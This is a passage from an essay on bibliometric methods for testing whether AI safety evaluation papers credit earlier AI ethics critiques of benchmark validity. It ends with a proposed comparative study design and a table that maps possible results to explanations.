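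Newer studies suggest that a fair comparison should hold funding constant, and perhaps the use of AI writing tools. Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that the average age of references in papers at ten leading AI conferences from 2018 to 2022 was 4.79 years with industry funding, 4.92 with other funding and 5.03 with none. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, compared researchers before and after they apparently began to write with language models. Relative to non-users, adopters cited works that were about four and a half months (0.379 years) newer. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that the tools caused this, and their data end in June 2024, before models could do much literature research.

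Both differences are much smaller than the one between Gehrmann's two fields. In 2025, the average reference was 5.0 years old in papers on evaluation metrics and 3.6 in papers on reward models, although both groups of researchers do nearly the same job. A researcher who compared safety papers with only one neighbouring field could therefore get quite different answers depending on which field she chose. She can partly avoid this by also counting how often the same safety papers cite other works from 2021 that made similar points. If haste is the problem, those works should be under-cited too.

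### Looking for citations that ought to exist

Some researchers compare actual citations with an expected number instead of judging relevance themselves. Gnewuch and colleagues divide the citations a group of papers receives by the number it would receive if citations were proportional to its share of all papers. If AI ethics produced 10% of AI papers and received 5% of safety researchers' citations, the ratio would be 0.5. The weakness of this method is that it treats every paper as equally relevant to every other. An engineer who studies the inner workings of a neural network has no reason to give AI ethics a tenth of her references, but her paper still lowers the ratio.

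Two papers that cite the same obscure works are probably about the same thing, so one would expect the later paper to cite the earlier. *Homophily and missing links in citation networks* (Ciotti, Bonaventura and colleagues, 2015) tested this idea on 450,084 physics articles published between 1893 and 2009.

1. They sorted the cited articles by how many citations each had received, because sharing a reference to a famous review means less than sharing one to an article that hardly anyone cites.
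2. For each pair of articles, they counted the shared references within each of these classes.
3. They calculated how likely the pair was to share that many by chance. If a class contains *N* articles, and the two papers cite *a* and *b* of them, the chance of exactly *x* in common is C(*a*, *x*) × C(*N* − *a*, *b* − *x*) / C(*N*, *b*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*.
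4. They kept only pairs with a very improbable overlap, after a correction for the huge number of pairs tested.
5. They checked whether the later article in each pair cited the earlier.

Suppose a class contains 1,000 articles and two papers each cite ten of them. If the citations were random, the papers would share 0.1 references on average, and the probability of sharing three or more would be about one in 12,000. A pair that shares three is therefore probably related.

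With a lenient threshold in step 4, the later article cited the earlier one in about 35% of pairs. With a very strict threshold, which kept only closely related pairs, the figure was 73%. In one case, a research group published four articles on electric discharges without citing a closely related one by another group in the same journal. The other group had also not cited an earlier article by the first group. Ciotti and colleagues think the two groups were probably unaware of each other, but they acknowledge that a missing citation can also mean the earlier work wasn't relevant.

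Their method would probably miss the omissions that people complain about in AI, because it finds authors who read the same literature and still overlooked each other. Apollo cited mostly technical papers, while Jacobs and Wallach cited Messick and political scientists, so the two reference lists have little in common. The method detects less the more completely two fields ignore each other.

Measuring credit also requires accurate reference data. Nguyen and Eger checked a sample from Semantic Scholar, the free database that Singh and Gehrmann also used, and found that it omitted some references and listed others that the papers did not contain. Such mistakes largely cancel out in an average over thousands of papers. But in a search for six works in 40 papers, a single missing entry can make a paper that gives credit appear not to, so a researcher should check the papers directly.

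### What a citation is for

A citation count gives the same weight to a careful discussion of Raji's argument and a passing mention of her definition. Researchers can avoid this by reading the sentence around each citation and classifying it, for instance as crediting a claim, borrowing a method, supplying a definition or giving background. People disagree about such categories. In *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), annotators checked citations labelled as updates of an earlier work, accepted 64% of them, and moved another 22% to the category of direct extensions. If a fifth of citations are classified as crediting a claim, errors of this size could easily double or halve that figure.

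Automatic measures are biased toward frequent mentions. Semantic Scholar, for example, marks some citations as "highly influential" based mainly on how often the citing paper mentions the work. A paper that repeatedly cites Raji's definition of a benchmark would score well even if it never mentioned her criticism of benchmarks.

A citation also doesn't prove that anyone read the work. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that the same wrong title, "Aug-Mix", appears in the reference lists of 16 papers at three major AI conferences, probably because authors copied the reference from one another. Language models may make this harder to judge. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that papers written with the help of language models cite more works on a wider range of topics, and warned that some of these works may have little to do with the argument. A rising citation rate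 for the critiques after 2024 could therefore mean that evaluators had discovered them or that language models had added the citations.

### When an idea outgrows its source

A missing citation is sometimes a sign of influence, because an idea can become so familiar that people use it without citing its source. Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Newcomers may never learn where the idea came from. Einstein's paper on the field equations of gravitation, which cosmologists rely on, has only 611 citations according to *Scale-free identity* (2024).

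Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, counted such cases in physics. They used a program to find catchphrases that physicists associate with one or a few founding papers, such as "quantum discord", and identified 343 such topics. A paper that uses the catchphrase without citing a founding paper contains a "hidden citation". On average, the founding papers had about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones, and the 1981 paper on cosmological inflation had 8.8 times as many. The probability that someone who used a catchphrase also cited a founding paper fell by about 20% over 20 years.

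Hidden citations, where a paper uses a phrase without citing its source, can be counted only if the phrase points to one source. "Quantum mechanics" is too general. So is "construct validity", which also points to psychologists of the 1950s rather than to Jacobs and Wallach. Hidden citations of *Stochastic Parrots* could be counted because its title has become a catchphrase, but it would be hard to do the same for the other critiques.

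Meng and colleagues also found that, for most of the topics they examined closely, around 60% of the papers with a hidden citation cited another work, often a review or a book, that cited the founding paper. A study of the critiques should count this indirect credit separately. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) points out that review articles can suppress citations to original work, and a safety evaluator who cites Bean and colleagues' review may feel that she has credited everyone in it.

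The usual mistake in tracing indirect credit is to count too much of it. For example, the review by Bean and colleagues cites Raji and colleagues for the definition of a benchmark. If an evaluator cites that review for a complaint about validity, a citation map places the evaluator's paper two steps from Raji's, even though nobody credited Raji with the complaint.

A falling citation rate is ambiguous because of obliteration. Suppose (again the numbers are invented) that in 2022, 40 papers made one of the critics' claims and 20 of them cited a critique, while in 2026, 400 papers made the claim and 80 cited a critique. The rate fell from 50% to 20%, but the number of papers citing a critique quadrupled. The rate may have fallen because the claim became common knowledge, because people now cite reviews for it, or because newcomers who have never heard of the critics reached it independently.

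One can often distinguish these cases by how a paper presents the idea. People mention common knowledge in half a sentence without arguing for it, whereas someone who thinks an idea is new explains it, gives examples and may call for research on it. Li and colleagues cited only recent works on poor construct validity, which looks like a case of newer papers displacing older ones.

### Evidence from texts and from people

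If a paper cites none of the critiques, a researcher can still compare its text with the text of the critiques. A language model can search thousands of papers for passages that make one of the five claims, and people can then check those passages for details that the critics added, such as the list of seven kinds of validity. The likely mistake is to conclude that a paper borrowed from the critiques when it only discusses the same subject. To find out how often this happens, the researcher can run the same search on papers from 2015, where any apparent borrowing must be a false alarm because the critiques did not exist yet.

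Other evidence concerns whether the authors had come across the critiques. A course syllabus or a team's reading list can show that someone had the opportunity to read a paper, but not that they read it. Earlier versions of a paper, which preprint servers keep, are more informative. A reference that first appears in the second version probably came from a reviewer or a reader. If a reference disappears from the final version, the authors knew the work and dropped it, though perhaps only to meet a page limit.

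Researchers could also ask authors which critiques they knew. But people forget where they picked up an idea, and someone who left out a paper on purpose has a reason to deny knowing it. Others will claim to know a famous paper they have never read. A questionnaire can partly correct for these false claims of familiarity by mixing invented titles with those of the real critiques. If 10% of authors say they recognise a paper that doesn't exist, the researcher knows roughly how much to discount the recognition rates for the real ones.

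### A study that a small team could do

A few people could do a useful version of this in several months.

The team collects safety evaluation papers published from 2024 to 2026 from conferences and from lab and institute websites, including blog posts and technical reports. It reads them in random order until it finds 60 that meet the eligibility rule. With 60 papers in each group, the team would have about an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 25 percentage points, such as 30% versus 55%. If one candidate in five is eligible, the team must look through about 300 papers for each group.

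A paper is eligible if its own text makes at least one of the five claims, in any words. Two people judge this separately, using copies without author names or references so that they can't favour anyone. The team excludes papers co-written by the original critics because they would add self-citations.

The comparison group consists of 60 papers on other kinds of AI evaluation, such as tests of translation or medical advice. The team matches them to the safety papers by claim, year, type of publication and whether the authors work for a company. It also counts how often each group cites Bowman and Dahl's 2021 paper on fixing benchmarks, which is as old as the AI ethics critiques and makes some of the same points, but comes from language research. The paper is an imperfect control because it has some ties to the critics, but it would help show whether safety papers overlook AI ethics in particular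 or work from 2021 in general.

For each claim, two readers record whether the authors present it as new, as a lesson from practice or as common knowledge. They also record what the authors cite for it: one of the six critiques, a later review, an older work from psychology, another source or nothing. If a paper cites a critique for something other than the claim, the readers note that in a separate column. A third person settles disagreements, and the team reports how often the two readers agreed after allowing for chance. At 45 minutes per paper, reading 120 papers twice takes 180 hours.

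The team then sends the authors a questionnaire with a short list of real and invented titles and asks which ones they knew when they wrote the paper. It saves the question of why they left any of those out for the end, so that nobody guesses the purpose too early.

The team should publish all these rules before it starts. Otherwise it could keep adjusting the eligibility rule until the answer pleased somebody.

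| Result | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Safety papers cite the critiques less than the comparison papers do, but cite Bowman and Dahl equally often | Distance from AI ethics in particular |
| Both groups rarely cite the critiques or Bowman and Dahl | A habit throughout AI evaluation, such as haste or a preference for new work |
| Authors present the claim as new, cite nobody and don't recognise the critiques | Rediscovery |
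| Authors report the claim as a lesson from practice or draw on psychology, and don't recognise the critiques | Independent origin |
| Authors cite no critique but repeat details that the critics added | Unacknowledged influence |
| Authors cite a review that credits the critics with the same claim | Indirect credit |
| Authors increasingly mention the claim in passing and cite nobody | Obliteration by incorporation |
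| Authors recognise the critiques but left them out | Knowing omission, or a judgement that they weren't relevant |

Papers will probably fall into different rows, so the result would be the share of papers in each row rather than a single verdict. The last row is the least reliable because it depends on authors admitting what they knew, and those who knowingly left out earlier critiques are the least likely to answer. The team should therefore report the response rate for each group and treat the share of knowing omissions as a minimum.
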